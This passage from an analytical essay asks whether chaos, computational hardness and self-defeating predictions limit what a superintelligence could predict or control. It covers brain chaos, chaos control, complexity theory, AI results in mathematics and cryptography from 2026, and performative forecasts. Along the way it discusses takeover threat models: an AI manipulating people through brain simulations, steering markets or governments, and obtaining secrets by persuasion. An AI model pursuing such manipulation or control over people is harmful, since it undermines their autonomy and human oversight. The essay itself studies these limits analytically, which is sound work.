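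### Chaos in the brain

Heninger and Johnson's suggestion that chaos makes people harder to control rests mostly on evidence about neurons. *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (AI Impacts, 2023) reports that single neurons, small networks of neurons and networks in the sense organs can all behave chaotically in some conditions and not in others. When neurons are chaotic, their Lyapunov time, 1/λ, is typically less than a second. It concludes that even the most accurate possible copy of a brain would stop matching the original within a second.

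That confuses the Lyapunov time with the prediction horizon. The Lyapunov time is how long an error takes to grow by a factor of e, or about 2.7. If the Lyapunov time is one second and the copy's initial error is a millionth of what the forecaster can tolerate, the horizon is ln(10⁶) ≈ 14 seconds. But no realistic improvement would extend the horizon from seconds to days.

A superintelligence might try to manipulate someone by testing thousands of messages on a simulation of their brain and sending the one that worked best. If the person's response depends on chaotic activity, the simulation will often predict it wrongly. AI Impacts thinks such chaos also makes it less likely that a precisely designed image or text could reliably trigger a particular response. It concludes that people may be harder to "hack" than many writers on AI risk suppose.

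This conclusion depends on two assumptions that AI Impacts has not established. The first is that chaos in neurons affects the decisions a manipulator cares about. AI Impacts grants that the relevant parts of the brain may not be chaotic, and that chaotic activity can have predictable statistics. It also notes that researchers can rarely distinguish chaos from noise in recordings of the whole brain. People predict each other well enough to keep appointments and run shops, which means much of their behavior must be predictable despite any chaos in their brains.

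The second is that a manipulator needs a detailed simulation. A fraudster who sends the same message to 1,000 people, each with a 1% chance of falling for it, can be more than 99.99% sure of catching at least one, if their responses are independent. The fraudster can't predict who it will be, but may not care. Chaos is a better defence when a manipulator has to win over a particular person at a particular moment. AI Impacts says an obvious check, which it had not done, would be to look at how well people can already brainwash each other. Experiments on AI persuasion now provide more direct evidence.

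### Steering with small corrections

An agent acts open-loop if it carries out a plan fixed in advance without observing the results, and closed-loop if it observes the results and corrects its course. Nobody could write down in advance every movement of the steering wheel for an hour's drive, but drivers easily stay in their lane that long because they correct each small error before it grows.

Chaos makes long open-loop plans fail, because they can't be corrected along the way. AI Impacts describes a story in which an AI confined to a computer says something that slightly changes a person's tone of voice in their next conversation. This sets off a chain of events that ends with factories making deadly nanotechnology. No intelligence could plan such a chain in advance, because it would pass through a chaotic system at some point. An AI that could watch what happened and intervene again would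 face a much easier problem.

Around 1950, the mathematician John von Neumann predicted: "All stable processes, we shall predict. All unstable processes, we shall control" (quoted in Dubé and Després, *The Control of Dynamical Systems*, 2000). The physicist Freeman Dyson argued in 1985 that von Neumann was mistaken, because a small push on a chaotic system leads only to another chaotic motion. Most people shared Dyson's view until 1990, when Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke found a way to control chaos.

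Their method uses the fact that a chaotic system typically has a practically endless supply of unstable periodic orbits, which are repeating paths that it leaves after the slightest disturbance. The controller first studies the system to find a suitable orbit. It measures how a small deviation δx from the orbit grows in one step, by a factor U, and how far a small change in some adjustable setting p moves the next state, by a factor V. It then waits, because a chaotic system sooner or later comes close to each of these orbits by itself. When that happens, it changes the setting by

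δp = −(U / V) × δx,

which cancels the expected deviation at the next step. It measures again and repeats.

The rule 4x(1 − x) shows how small an adjustment this takes. Let the 4 be the adjustable setting p. The rule maps 0.75 to itself, so 0.75 is the simplest kind of periodic orbit, but deviations from it double at each step and change sign (U = −2). Suppose the sequence reaches 0.751. If nobody intervenes, the next number is about 0.748, and within about ten steps the sequence could be almost anywhere. Here V is 0.1875, so by the formula, the controller should raise p from 4 to about 4.0107 for one step. The next number is then 0.74999, and the following correction is about a hundred times smaller. The controller also doesn't have to wait long to start, because the sequence comes within 0.01 of 0.75 about once every 70 steps.

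*Control Principles of Complex Networks* (2015) lists real systems in which experimenters have made the method work: a magnetic ribbon, an electrical circuit, a laser, a loop of circulating fluid and a chemical reaction. *Control of chaos in the vicinity of the Earth--Moon L5 Lagrangian point* (2015) applies chaos control to keeping a spacecraft near a point where the gravity of the Earth and the Moon balances its orbital motion.

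Sensitivity to small disturbances can make a chaotic system easier to steer, because the system can amplify a well-timed small push enough to move its state a long way. In a stable system, that would take a large push. Shinbrot, Ditto and colleagues (1992), in *Using the sensitive dependence of chaos (the ‘‘butterfly effect’’) to direct trajectories*, reported the first experiment in which small pushes quickly brought a chaotic system from an arbitrary state to a chosen one. Shinbrot, Ott and colleagues (1992) found that a simple version of the procedure works even with noise.

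### How much information steering takes

Steering still requires information about the system, and the data-rate theorem gives the minimum rate. Suppose someone can nudge the pinball between bounces and knows its position to within an interval of width w. After the next bounce, the interval is 5w wide. A measurement that provides R bits can show which of 2^R equal parts of this interval the ball is in, which narrows the uncertainty to 5w / 2^R. To keep the uncertainty from growing, 2^R must be at least 5, which requires at least log₂ 5, or about 2.3, bits per bounce. With three bits, the uncertainty shrinks to 5/8 of its previous width with each bounce.

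In general, if an error grows by a factor of a per step, keeping it bounded takes more than log₂ a bits per step. When errors can grow in several independent directions, the minimum is the sum of the logarithms of their growth factors, as *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) explains. *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization* proves that, for a system with one unstable variable, even a noisy communication link must have a capacity of at least log₂ a.

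Predicting the ball's path 100 bounces ahead would require an initial error 5¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁷⁰, times smaller than the final tolerance. No instrument could provide the roughly 232 bits of extra precision this requires in a single measurement. Steering the ball for 100 bounces takes the same 232 bits in total, but they can be gathered at about 2.3 bits per bounce, so no single measurement has to be much finer than a fifth of the tolerance. A modest camera could do this if it were fast enough and the magnet were strong enough.

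Keeping a system within a region can take even less information than holding it to a particular path. Kawan (2020), in *Control of chaos with minimal information transfer*, shows that, under certain conditions, the minimum data rate for this is at least the system's total instability minus the part that never drives it out of the region. If the region contains an attractor, a set of states towards which the system moves by itself, the controller may need no information at all. Under the rule 4x(1 − x), for example, holding the sequence at 0.75 takes more than one bit per step, but keeping it between 0 and 1 takes none, because it never leaves that range. Achieving an outcome may therefore take almost no information if the route doesn't matter.

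### What limits steering

Expert pinball players, Heninger writes, catch the ball with the flippers, then aim it up a ramp that scores many points and returns it to the flippers. Each catch removes the accumulated error, so the 12-bounce limit starts again. That limit applies to forecasting bounces between the disks, and good players keep scoring by making sure they rarely need such forecasts. Heninger's account of the experts therefore suggests that chaos doesn't put a ceiling on skill, although he concludes that it does, because nobody can plan reliably for what they cannot predict.

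People have travelled to the Moon and survived winters in Antarctica without being able to predict the weather a month ahead, so chaos does not rule out effective planning. They build shelters that work in almost any weather, and they check and correct their course as they travel. To show that a superintelligence could do little better, one would have to argue that people have already found nearly all the useful regularities in the world and nearly all the ways around the unpredictable parts, which Heninger and Johnson do not claim.

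But steering requires continued access to the system. If the controller loses contact, its last correction keeps the system on course only until the prediction horizon, after which its influence is no more useful than a random push. Similarly, AI Impacts says that people can partly control the weather by seeding clouds, but only if they adjust their efforts every day. If an AI could influence a person only by constantly responding to their changing thoughts, that person might escape its influence by going somewhere without a phone for a week. But if the AI had caused a lasting change, such as a new belief or a signed contract, its influence would not wear off so easily.

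A controller can sometimes avoid this problem by changing the system. A rigid pendulum balanced upright normally falls over, but it stays up if its pivot vibrates up and down fast enough. The vibration makes the upright position stable, so small errors no longer grow and the controller doesn't need to observe the pendulum. Laws, walls and habits can stabilize people's behavior in a similar way. But such a change usually takes more power than a small nudge, and other people are more likely to notice it.

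Steering is also harder when someone else is pushing back. Suppose the deviation x from the desired path grows by a factor a at each step, and both a controller and an opponent can push on it:

xₙ₊₁ = a × xₙ + uₙ + wₙ.

Here uₙ is the controller's push and wₙ is the opponent's, which can be at most W in either direction. The controller sees the deviation xₙ but not the opponent's next push. At best, it can cancel the deviation it sees, which leaves a deviation of wₙ at the next step. That deviation grows to a × wₙ by the time the controller can respond. So to be sure of holding its course, the controller must be able to push by at least a × W, which for the pinball is five times the opponent's maximum.

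Faster reactions reduce this disadvantage. If the controller can respond in half the time, the deviation grows by a factor of only √a before each correction, or about 2.2 for the pinball. A fast controller can therefore manage with cruder predictions and much weaker pushes than a slow one. But an opponent that reacts quickly can undo a nudge before its effect has grown, without understanding the plan behind it.

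The calculation implies that disrupting a system's course is easier than holding it. To keep a market or a government on a particular path for years, an AI would have to keep overcoming everyone who pushed in other directions. It could more easily throw the market or government off course, but it could not predict where either would end up.

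## What takes too long to compute

Chaotic systems are hard to predict because nobody can measure their present state finely enough, but in chess both players see the whole board. The rules determine whether White, Black or neither side would win from any position if both played perfectly. A position is lost for the player to move if that player is checkmated or if every move leaves the opponent in a winning position. It is winning if at least one move leaves the opponent in a lost position. All other positions are draws. Working backwards from the final positions would show whether the opening position is won, lost or drawn, but nobody knows the answer. There are roughly 5 × 10⁴⁴ legal positions, and a machine that examined 10³⁰ per second would need about 16 million years to examine them all.

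Logical omniscience means knowing every logical consequence of what one knows. A logically omniscient reasoner who learned the rules of chess would know at once whether perfect play by both sides leads to a win for White, a win for Black or a draw. Standard probability theory assumes this ability, because it requires B to be at least as probable as A whenever A implies B. Anyone who is certain of the rules must therefore be certain of the result of perfect play. A grandmaster who thinks it 95% likely that perfect play leads to a draw is being sensible but violates this requirement, because the rules already determine the result. No real reasoner is logically omniscient, so even someone who knew every fact about the present and every law of nature would be ignorant of much that follows from them.

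### Missing information and missing computation

Secret messages show the difference between lacking information and lacking the time to work something out. In a one-time pad, two people share a string of random bits as long as the message. The sender flips the message's bits wherever the pad has a 1, the receiver flips the same bits back, and they never use the pad again. An eavesdropper who intercepts a six-letter message learns only its length. One pad would turn the intercepted text into ATTACK, and another, equally likely, would turn it into DEFEND. The mathematician Claude Shannon proved in the 1940s that the intercepted text gives no information about which message of that length was sent. A superintelligence might guess the message from other evidence, but thinking about the intercepted text would not improve its guess.

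Most encryption instead uses a short key, such as 256 bits for a message of any length. Computers usually store a letter in eight bits, but a letter of ordinary English carries only about one or two bits of information, so a wrong key almost always produces gibberish. After about 40 letters, probably only one key will produce readable text. The eavesdropper then has all the information needed to read the message and lacks only the computation. With 2²⁵⁶ (about 10⁷⁷) possible keys, finding the right one at 10³⁰ guesses per second would take about 2 × 10³⁹ years on average. A quantum computer could find it in roughly 2¹²⁸ steps, but it must do them one after another, which would take nearly 10²² years at a billion steps per second.

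Shannon's theorem applies to every possible method of attack, but the figure of 2 × 10³⁹ years applies only to trying keys one by one. Nobody has proved that there is no faster method.

### Problems that are easy to check and hard to solve

Many other problems seem to require a search. Computer scientist Lance Fortnow gives an example in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026). Suppose Facebook's owner asks an employee to find 300 users who are all friends with each other. Checking a proposed group is easy, because it contains only 44,850 pairs. But three billion users can form more than 10²²²⁸ groups of 300, and nobody knows a general method that is much faster than trying them all.

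A method takes polynomial time if the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size n, such as n² or n³. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, and NP is the class for which it can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for it would provide one for every problem in NP. Finding the largest group of people who are all friends with one another is NP-hard, and so is the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest tour of a list of cities. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP are different, which would mean that no polynomial-time method exists for any NP-hard problem. Fortnow reported on 3 December 2026 that nobody had proved that P and NP are different.

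If a problem with n items takes 2ⁿ steps, a computer a million times faster can handle only about 20 more items in the same time. If it takes n² steps, the faster computer can handle a thousand times as many. So if the important problems are exponential, a vast advantage in computing power might make little difference.

### Processes without a shortcut

The physicist Stephen Wolfram described a related limit, which he called computational irreducibility. A process is computationally irreducible if finding its state after n steps takes about as much work as running all n steps. Other processes have shortcuts. For example, we can work out which weekday 1 January 2100 will be without counting the days.

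Wolfram's best-known example, Rule 30, updates a row of black and white cells step by step. A cell is black at the next step if either its left neighbour is black or at least one of the cell itself and its right neighbour is black, but not both. Starting from a single black cell, the colours in the middle column look random. Wolfram suspected that the only way to find the millionth colour is to compute all the rows before it. His main evidence was that he and others had looked for a shortcut and not found one.

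A system can be chaotic without being irreducible. The rule 4x(1 − x) is chaotic, but it has a shortcut. If the first number is sin²θ, the number after n steps is sin²(2ⁿθ), so someone who knew the first number exactly could calculate the millionth directly. In Rule 30, we know the first row exactly but still have to compute each row in turn.

If an economy is irreducible, no superintelligence could find a formula for its future. It would have to simulate the economy step by step, though the simulation might run much faster than the economy itself. A fully detailed simulation would need an enormous computer, and errors in the starting data would soon make it inaccurate. But a planner may not need the details, and some larger features can be predicted without a simulation. The Rule 30 pattern, for example, widens by one cell on each side at every step, so it will be 2,000,001 cells wide after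 a million steps.

### Whether hardness would hold back a superintelligence

Some writers conclude from such limits that AI could never be much more capable than people. The essayist Gwern Branwen reconstructs their argument in *Complexity no Bar to AI*. According to this argument, most tasks an intelligent agent faces are NP-hard or worse, so any agent can solve only small cases of them. The best agent would solve slightly larger cases than the others, gain slightly more, and make little difference in the long run.

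The technologist Ramez Naam applied this reasoning to self-improvement. He assumed that designing a mind of intelligence N takes N² units of work. By his calculation, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could then design a new AI only 70% as intelligent as itself (√2 divided by 2). Gwern answers that the AI could easily copy itself, producing a mind just as intelligent. He adds that Naam's model keeps the amount of computing fixed, although a capable system could acquire more. These replies show that Naam's model is poor, but they don't show that self-improvement would be fast.

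Gwern's more important reply is that NP-hardness applies only to methods that must find the exact answer in every possible case. Most cases people care about are easier than the worst one. Researchers have found the shortest tour of as many as 85,900 cities, and by 2007 they had a tour of 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.0474% of the shortest. Programs also solve planning problems with more than a million true-or-false variables. The Facebook problem is easier in practice too, because Facebook allows each user at most 5,000 friends. A search can look among one person's friends at a time and skip everyone who has fewer than 299 friends.

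An agent can also change the problem. Warehouse robots may be worse than people at finding their way around, so companies put barcodes on the floor for them to follow. *10 quick takes about AGI*, a post on LessWrong, makes much the same case and says that complexity theory implies nothing practical about the limits of AI. In the comments, the post's author points out that someone who knew only the number of possible computer chip designs might have guessed that designing a modern chip would take an impossible amount of trial and error. Engineers managed it by reasoning about which designs would work and testing them as they went. One commenter objected that approximations introduce errors that add up over a long plan. These errors are a serious problem if the plan is fixed in advance, but much less so if the agent can correct its course.

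Gwern also argues that small advantages can add up to large effects. Suppose one side has a 55% chance of winning each round of a contest, and the rounds are independent. It then has about an 84% chance of winning most of 101 rounds and a 99.9% chance of winning most of 1,001. Gwern quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who wrote that robots wouldn't have to solve arbitrary NP problems quickly to defeat humanity, because "they'd merely need to be smarter than us".

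These replies defeat the claim that complexity rules out a decisive advantage, but they don't support near-omniscience. Gwern himself accepts that complexity results show that AIs would not be omnipotent. The replies are weakest when someone has deliberately made a problem hard. Cryptographers choose problems whose typical cases are as hard as possible, and an approximate answer doesn't help an attacker, because a key with 255 correct bits out of 256 decrypts nothing. The LessWrong author agrees that some ciphers would probably defeat even a superintelligence, but doubts that this would matter if it could destroy the people and computers using them.

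### What AI discovered about hard problems in 2026

Both sides of this argument had to rely on beliefs about which problems are hard. In October 2026, OpenAI released its models' solutions to 372 open problems in mathematics, including the Unique Games Conjecture, which is about the limits of approximation. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) describes the proof and its consequences.

A unique game is a puzzle in which each clue links two unknowns, so that the value of one fixes the value of the other. A clue might be that x is three hours later than y on a clock. If all the clues are consistent, the puzzle is easy to solve by guessing one value and following the clues to the rest. The unique games conjecture, now a theorem, is that a few inconsistent clues can make the puzzle extremely hard. If there are enough possible values, it is NP-hard even to distinguish puzzles in which 99% of the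 clues can be satisfied at once from puzzles in which at most 1% can.

Suppose a host wants to separate as many pairs of enemies as possible by seating the guests at two tables. An efficient method from the 1990s guarantees about 87.9% of the best possible number. By the theorem, guaranteeing noticeably more is NP-hard. This limits Gwern's reply about approximation, because for many problems a good enough approximation is as hard to guarantee as the exact answer. But the result is about the worst case, and the host may easily do better with an ordinary guest list.

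The proof also shows what it means to lack logical omniscience. The theorem had always followed from the axioms of mathematics, and proving it required no new observation of the world, but many experts had doubted it. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the problem for years, told Aaronson that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code".

Other supposed limits turned out not to exist. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three variables. The exponential-time hypothesis (1999) was that solving it for n variables always takes at least 2^(cn) steps, for some fixed c greater than zero. In *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016), Fortnow thought computer scientists were unlikely to disprove a stronger version soon. Ten years later, models at OpenAI and Anthropic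 refuted both versions. According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), the company's model found the core of the method on 16 October without human input, while writing 14 million tokens (pieces of words).

Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that OpenAI's method replaces the exponent cn with one that grows like n log log n / √(log n), which is smaller than cn for any fixed c once n is large enough. But Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the method tries every possibility whenever there are fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and conditions, and the observable universe contains only about 2²⁶⁶ atoms. The method also offers nothing new for the travelling salesman problem. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow predicts that no version of the method will ever beat the programs already used for problems like 3-SAT.

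Gasarch describes two similar cases in *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026). The first is finding three numbers that add up to zero in a list of n numbers. Researchers widely believed that no method could improve on about n² steps by even a small power of n, but Anthropic found one that takes about n^1.9992. Ignoring constant factors, that saves about 2% of the work on a list of a trillion numbers. The second is finding the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network, where the exponent fell from 3 to 2.9995. Of four hardness assumptions that Gasarch had favoured, AI refuted three and proved the fourth, the Unique Games Conjecture.

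His tally covers only the assumptions that AI had settled, so it doesn't mean that three quarters of all such assumptions are false. In *Open No More* (2026), Fortnow reports that OpenAI's models had solved fewer than 10% of the problems they were given. The rest may be false, true but very hard to prove, or solvable with a better model.

AI also proved a long-suspected limit on computing the permanent of a table of numbers. For a two-by-two table with entries a, b, c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For larger tables, each is a longer sum of products, and the permanent still has only plus signs. A computer can find the determinant in polynomial time. Aaronson (2026) reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that on 23 November Anthropic and OpenAI both released proofs that no method using only addition and multiplication can compute the permanent in polynomial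 time. Anthropic's proof shows that such a method needs at least about 2^((log n)^(4/3)) operations for an n-by-n table, up to a constant in the exponent. That is more than any polynomial but far fewer than the roughly 2ⁿ operations the best known method takes.

This result, called VP ≠ VNP, is the algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP but does not imply it. Ordinary programs can do more than add and multiply, and Fortnow writes in *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that the proof offers no way to handle their full power. Even an answer to P versus NP might not settle what a superintelligence could do. Fortnow notes that P could equal NP through a method too slow to use, and that even if P ≠ NP, programs could still work well on every problem people care about.

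### An attack on encryption

Anthropic's work on lattice cryptography was a more practical test. This encryption hides a secret in equations with small errors, and the United States has adopted versions of it as standards because it is meant to resist quantum computers. In November 2026, Anthropic published a new quantum attack. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel of cryptographers, explains why the attack doesn't break the standards.

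The attack takes about n^(O(log n)) steps, where n measures the size of each component of the system and the number of components stays fixed. This grows much more slowly than cryptographers had expected, but the O leaves out an enormous constant in the exponent. If that constant were 1, the attack would take n^(log₂ n) steps, which is 2⁶⁴ for the standards' n = 256 and which large computing centres can already manage. CIRG estimates that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few to break the weakest version of the standards. Older attacks need far fewer operations, but still far more than anyone can carry out. The standards increase security by adding components rather than by raising n, so the growth rate that Anthropic discovered doesn't directly apply to them.

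A scaling formula can therefore make a method look far more useful than it is, just as NP-hardness can make an easy case look hopeless. CIRG nevertheless expects someone to improve the attack soon, and advises combining encryption systems that rest on different mathematics. Anthropic also strengthened the case for less structured lattice encryption. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'*, reports that unreleased models at both companies had found other, unpublished cryptographic weaknesses, and that the companies recommended a faster move to quantum-resistant systems.

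### Missing ideas and proved limits

Some computations seemed to take too long only because nobody had thought of a faster method. The evidence for the exponential-time hypothesis was that capable people had tried to find a faster method and failed. Their failure is good evidence about what people can do, but much weaker evidence about what a system could do if it may think of things they would not. The security of a 256-bit key rests on the same kind of evidence. Most such assumptions have no known practical weakness, so it would not be surprising if the key stayed secure against a superintelligence, but this is not certain.

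Other limits are theorems, which no amount of intelligence will overturn. Nothing can decrypt a message encrypted with a one-time pad from the intercepted text alone, and no program can determine for every program whether it will eventually stop. The reduction in the Unique Games theorem is also proved, but the limits that follow from it hold only if P ≠ NP.

Even if a theorem shows that a computation would take too long, there may be other ways to get the same information. Gwern lists ways the US National Security Agency has obtained secrets without breaking the mathematics behind encryption, such as intercepting computers in the post to install bugs and tapping fibre-optic cables. A superintelligence that could not decrypt a message might read it on the sender's screen or persuade the recipient to forward it.

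## Predicting something that reacts to the prediction

People often change their behaviour when they hear a forecast of it, whereas a chess position stays the same whatever anyone predicts. Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, describes a very simple machine that also reacts to predictions, a box with a red light and a green light. If someone feeds it the prediction that it will flash green, it flashes red, and vice versa.

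The box reads any prediction announced to it and does the opposite, so no announced prediction can be right. Rummens and Cuypers (2009) set out the argument in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*. Call the announced prediction P and the box's action A. The prediction is right if P = A, but the box makes A = not-P. A correct prediction would therefore require P = not-P, which is impossible. Knowing more about the wiring or using a faster computer doesn't help.

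This is true even in a deterministic world. Suppose a predictor that cannot solve the equation prints "red" by default. The box will then flash green, and everyone, including the predictor, can work this out in advance. But the predictor cannot give the box this prediction and be right, because printing "green" would make the box flash red. The predictor can still write "green" on another slip and seal it in an envelope, and that prediction will be right because the box never reads it.

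The box therefore limits only what a superintelligence could truthfully tell it, not what the superintelligence could know about it. A system working against people would have little reason to tell them how it expects them to behave. People could defeat a secret forecast only by stealing it, working it out themselves or acting in a way that could not be forecast.

### Out-calculating the predictor

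Philosophers have argued for decades about whether someone could make such a forecast if they kept it secret. Karl Popper claimed in 1950 that a predictor could never fully predict its own future, even in a world of classical physics. One of his arguments was that a computer could not foresee whether it would later answer a certain undecidable question about its own information. Rummens and Cuypers reply that a better computer could respond to such questions with an error message, and that this response would be easy to foresee.

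In 1965, Michael Scriven imagined someone, the avoider, whose main aim is to make any prediction of their choice turn out wrong. Nobody tells the avoider the prediction, but the avoider has the same information as the predictor and can repeat its calculation. The avoider works out the prediction this way and then does something else. The predictor gains nothing by reversing its answer at the last moment, because the avoider's calculation will include the reversal. Scriven concluded that human behaviour is essentially unpredictable.

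In *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966), Lewis and Richardson found that this argument assumes the predictor and the avoider can both finish their calculations. The predictor has to calculate what the avoider will do, including the avoider's own calculations about the predictor, and the avoider has to do the same for the predictor. Each may therefore need to calculate more than the other, which is impossible for both. If the predictor has enough computing power to finish, the avoider may run out of time and fail to escape prediction, but if the avoider has more, the predictor can only guess. So for any predictor there may be an avoider who can escape it, but it doesn't follow that any single avoider can escape every predictor.

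A superintelligence would presumably calculate far more than any person, so people could not expect to escape its secret forecasts this way. But Rummens and Cuypers point out that if the predictor has to reveal its forecast some time before the action, its speed no longer matters, and even a box with two lights can make its forecast wrong.

Ismael asks why a deterministic world does not contain a perfect predictor. The past determines the future only if one includes everything that could affect that future, and a predictor inside the world can never observe all of that in time. Light from the sun takes about eight minutes to reach the Earth, so nobody here can yet have seen everything that will affect us ten minutes from now. This gap hardly matters for a box on a table, which defeats announced predictions even when the predictor has all the relevant information, because the prediction is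 itself one of the causes of what happens. Ismael thinks a prediction's effect on the outcome is negligible for tides but very disruptive in social life.

### Two predictors that predict each other

The physicist David Wolpert turned this kind of argument into a theorem. He first published it in *Physical limits of inference* (2007) and gave a simpler version in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017). He starts with all the histories of the universe that the laws of physics allow. An inference device has a set-up, which includes the question it is considering, and a yes-or-no answer. Each history fixes both. The device can infer a quantity if, for each possible value, some set-up guarantees that the device correctly answers whether the quantity has that value. This definition covers observation, memory and control as well as prediction.

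Every device has something it cannot infer. If someone asks it "Will your answer be no?", both yes and no are wrong. Wolpert's theorem extends this problem to pairs of devices. Suppose Bob and Alice are independent devices, meaning that the question one considers never restricts which question the other can consider. Someone asks Bob whether Alice will answer yes, and asks Alice whether Bob will answer no. If Bob correctly answers yes, then Alice answers yes, which is wrong because Bob did not answer no. If Bob correctly answers no, then Alice answers no, which is wrong because Bob did answer no. They cannot both be right, so no two independent devices can infer each other. The proof does not rely on chaos or on any limit to computing power.

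The theorem rules out a guarantee of being right every time, but near-perfect mutual prediction is possible. Suppose Bob and Alice each consider one of two questions, whether the other will answer yes or whether the other will answer no. They can both be right when they consider the same question, but one of them must be wrong when they consider different questions. If they consider different questions 4% of the time and share the errors equally, each is right 98% of the time. If each chooses a question by tossing a fair coin, they choose different questions half the time, and each can be right only 75% of the time. On Wolpert's scale, where 0 means guessing and 1 means perfect accuracy, each scores ½. Wolpert proves that in this case the product of their scores cannot exceed ¼.

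A system could get every question about what another predictor will answer wrong and still be nearly omniscient, because most questions that matter to a plan are about other things. The theorem also allows one device to infer all the others, as long as they cannot infer it. Marshall (2018), in *New proof reveals fundamental limits of scientific knowledge*, reports that Wolpert jokingly calls a related result the "monotheism theorem" because it permits at most one device with the greatest possible knowledge. A superintelligence could predict every person without violating either result.

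### Acting at random

People who don't know the forecast can still make their choices unpredictable by choosing at random. In matching pennies, a predictor and an opponent each show heads or tails. The predictor wins a penny if the coins match and loses one if they don't. Suppose the opponent shows heads with probability p, independently each round. A predictor who always shows heads gains p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 pennies a round on average, and one who always shows tails gains 1 − 2p. The most any predictor can gain on average is therefore |2p − 1|, however intelligent it is. This is 0.2 pennies a round when p = 0.6 and zero when p = 0.5.

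This protection works only if the chance of heads is one half given everything the predictor knows, including the earlier rounds. People are bad at this without help because they tend to switch too often. Someone who shows heads exactly half the time but switches in 60% of rounds still loses an average of 0.2 pennies a round to a predictor who bets on a switch. Tossing a coin solves this, provided the predictor cannot see the result or calculate how the coin will land. Lewis and Richardson mention a quantum randomiser as an alternative, but note that it makes a person only as unpredictable as the randomiser.

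Randomness protects only choices between options that are about equally good. Suppose a convoy can take either of two roads, and an attacker can ambush only one. If the roads are equally good, a coin toss halves the attacker's chance of success. If one road is blocked, the attacker knows the convoy has to take the other. If the attacker has enough people to cover both roads, an unpredictable choice doesn't help. The coin toss also doesn't hide when the convoy will leave or where it is going.

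### When people can read an AI's strategy

Ismail (2022), in *Political economy of superhuman AI*, proves that a superhuman AI cannot exist under three assumptions. By his definition, such an AI does better than a representative human in at least one game and never does worse in any. Its strategy must also never be below average in the judgement of human experts. His assumptions are:

- **Access:** the human can read the AI's program and knows its strategy throughout the game.
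- **Rationality:** the human chooses the best reply to that strategy.
- **Freedom of the Mind:** the AI cannot copy the human's brain to predict their choices.

The proof uses the centipede game, in which two players take turns to stop or continue while the total prize grows. Suppose that a player who stops on turn n gets n + 1 pounds and the other gets n − 1, and that if nobody stops by turn 10, each gets 10. Anyone who expects the other player to stop on the next turn does better by stopping now. Applied backwards from turn 10, this reasoning implies that the first player should stop immediately and take 2 pounds. In experiments, however, people usually continue for several turns and earn more, so an AI that stopped immediately would be playing below average. If it planned to stop on turn 8 instead, the human could read this in its program and stop on turn 7, getting 8 pounds and leaving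 the AI with 6.

Ismail accepts that the theorem fails without any one of the three assumptions. The access assumption is especially demanding, because the human has to know what the AI would do at every point in every game. The definition is also very strict. Under the rules in my example, an AI that always stopped immediately would tie with the human over two games in which they swap roles, since each would take 2 pounds when moving first, so only the experts' judgement disqualifies it. An AI could fail this definition and still win nearly every contest in which its strategy was secret. The theorem shows the value of knowing an opponent's strategy while hiding one's own, but an AI that could predict people would have the same advantage over them.

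### When a public forecast can still be right

Unlike the box, people often react to forecasts by degrees, which can make a correct public forecast possible. Suppose 80% of drivers would take a bridge if nobody published a forecast. If a forecaster announces that a share P will take it, some drivers avoid the expected traffic, and the actual share is R(P) = 0.9 − 0.5P. A forecast of 80% is wrong because it lowers the actual share to 50%, but a forecast of 60% is correct because 60% of drivers then take the bridge.

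Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, proved that such a forecast exists under fairly general conditions. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, explains that it is enough for the quantity to stay within fixed limits and for R to have no jumps. For example, if the quantity is a share between 0% and 100%, the actual share cannot be below a forecast of 0% or above a forecast of 100%. Because R has no jumps, the forecast and the actual share must be equal at some point as the forecast rises from 0% to 100%.

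Finding that point may be much harder because, as Palacio-Vera notes, the forecaster has to know R, which depends on how much people believe the forecast. In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) found that even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it uses only a very narrow class of data.

If R jumps, there may be no correct forecast. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) gives a simplified example from the Covid pandemic. Policymakers impose social distancing if the forecast probability of many cases is above one half, and distancing always prevents them. A forecast above one half therefore leads to few cases, and any other forecast leads to many. The forecaster can avoid this problem by predicting many cases without distancing and few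 with it, because both predictions stay true whatever the policymakers do.

Perdomo (2025) proves in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that a forecaster who may choose among forecasts at random can efficiently find predictions that are accurate on average, even when reactions jump. In the Covid example, the forecaster could announce 49% half the time and 51% the other half. Many cases would follow every forecast of 49% and few would follow every forecast of 51%, so many cases would occur half the time, close to the average forecast. But such a forecast would be useless for deciding what to do. Perdomo shows more generally that predictions can pass demanding tests of accuracy while explaining none of the variation in outcomes.

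### Forecasts that make themselves true

Sometimes any one of several conflicting forecasts would come true if someone announced it. If depositors believe a forecast that their bank will fail, they may withdraw their money and cause it to fail, while a forecast that it will survive may keep it open. *Price as Focal Point* (2026) argues that this effect is strongest in financial markets, where the people who see a forecast largely determine the outcome.

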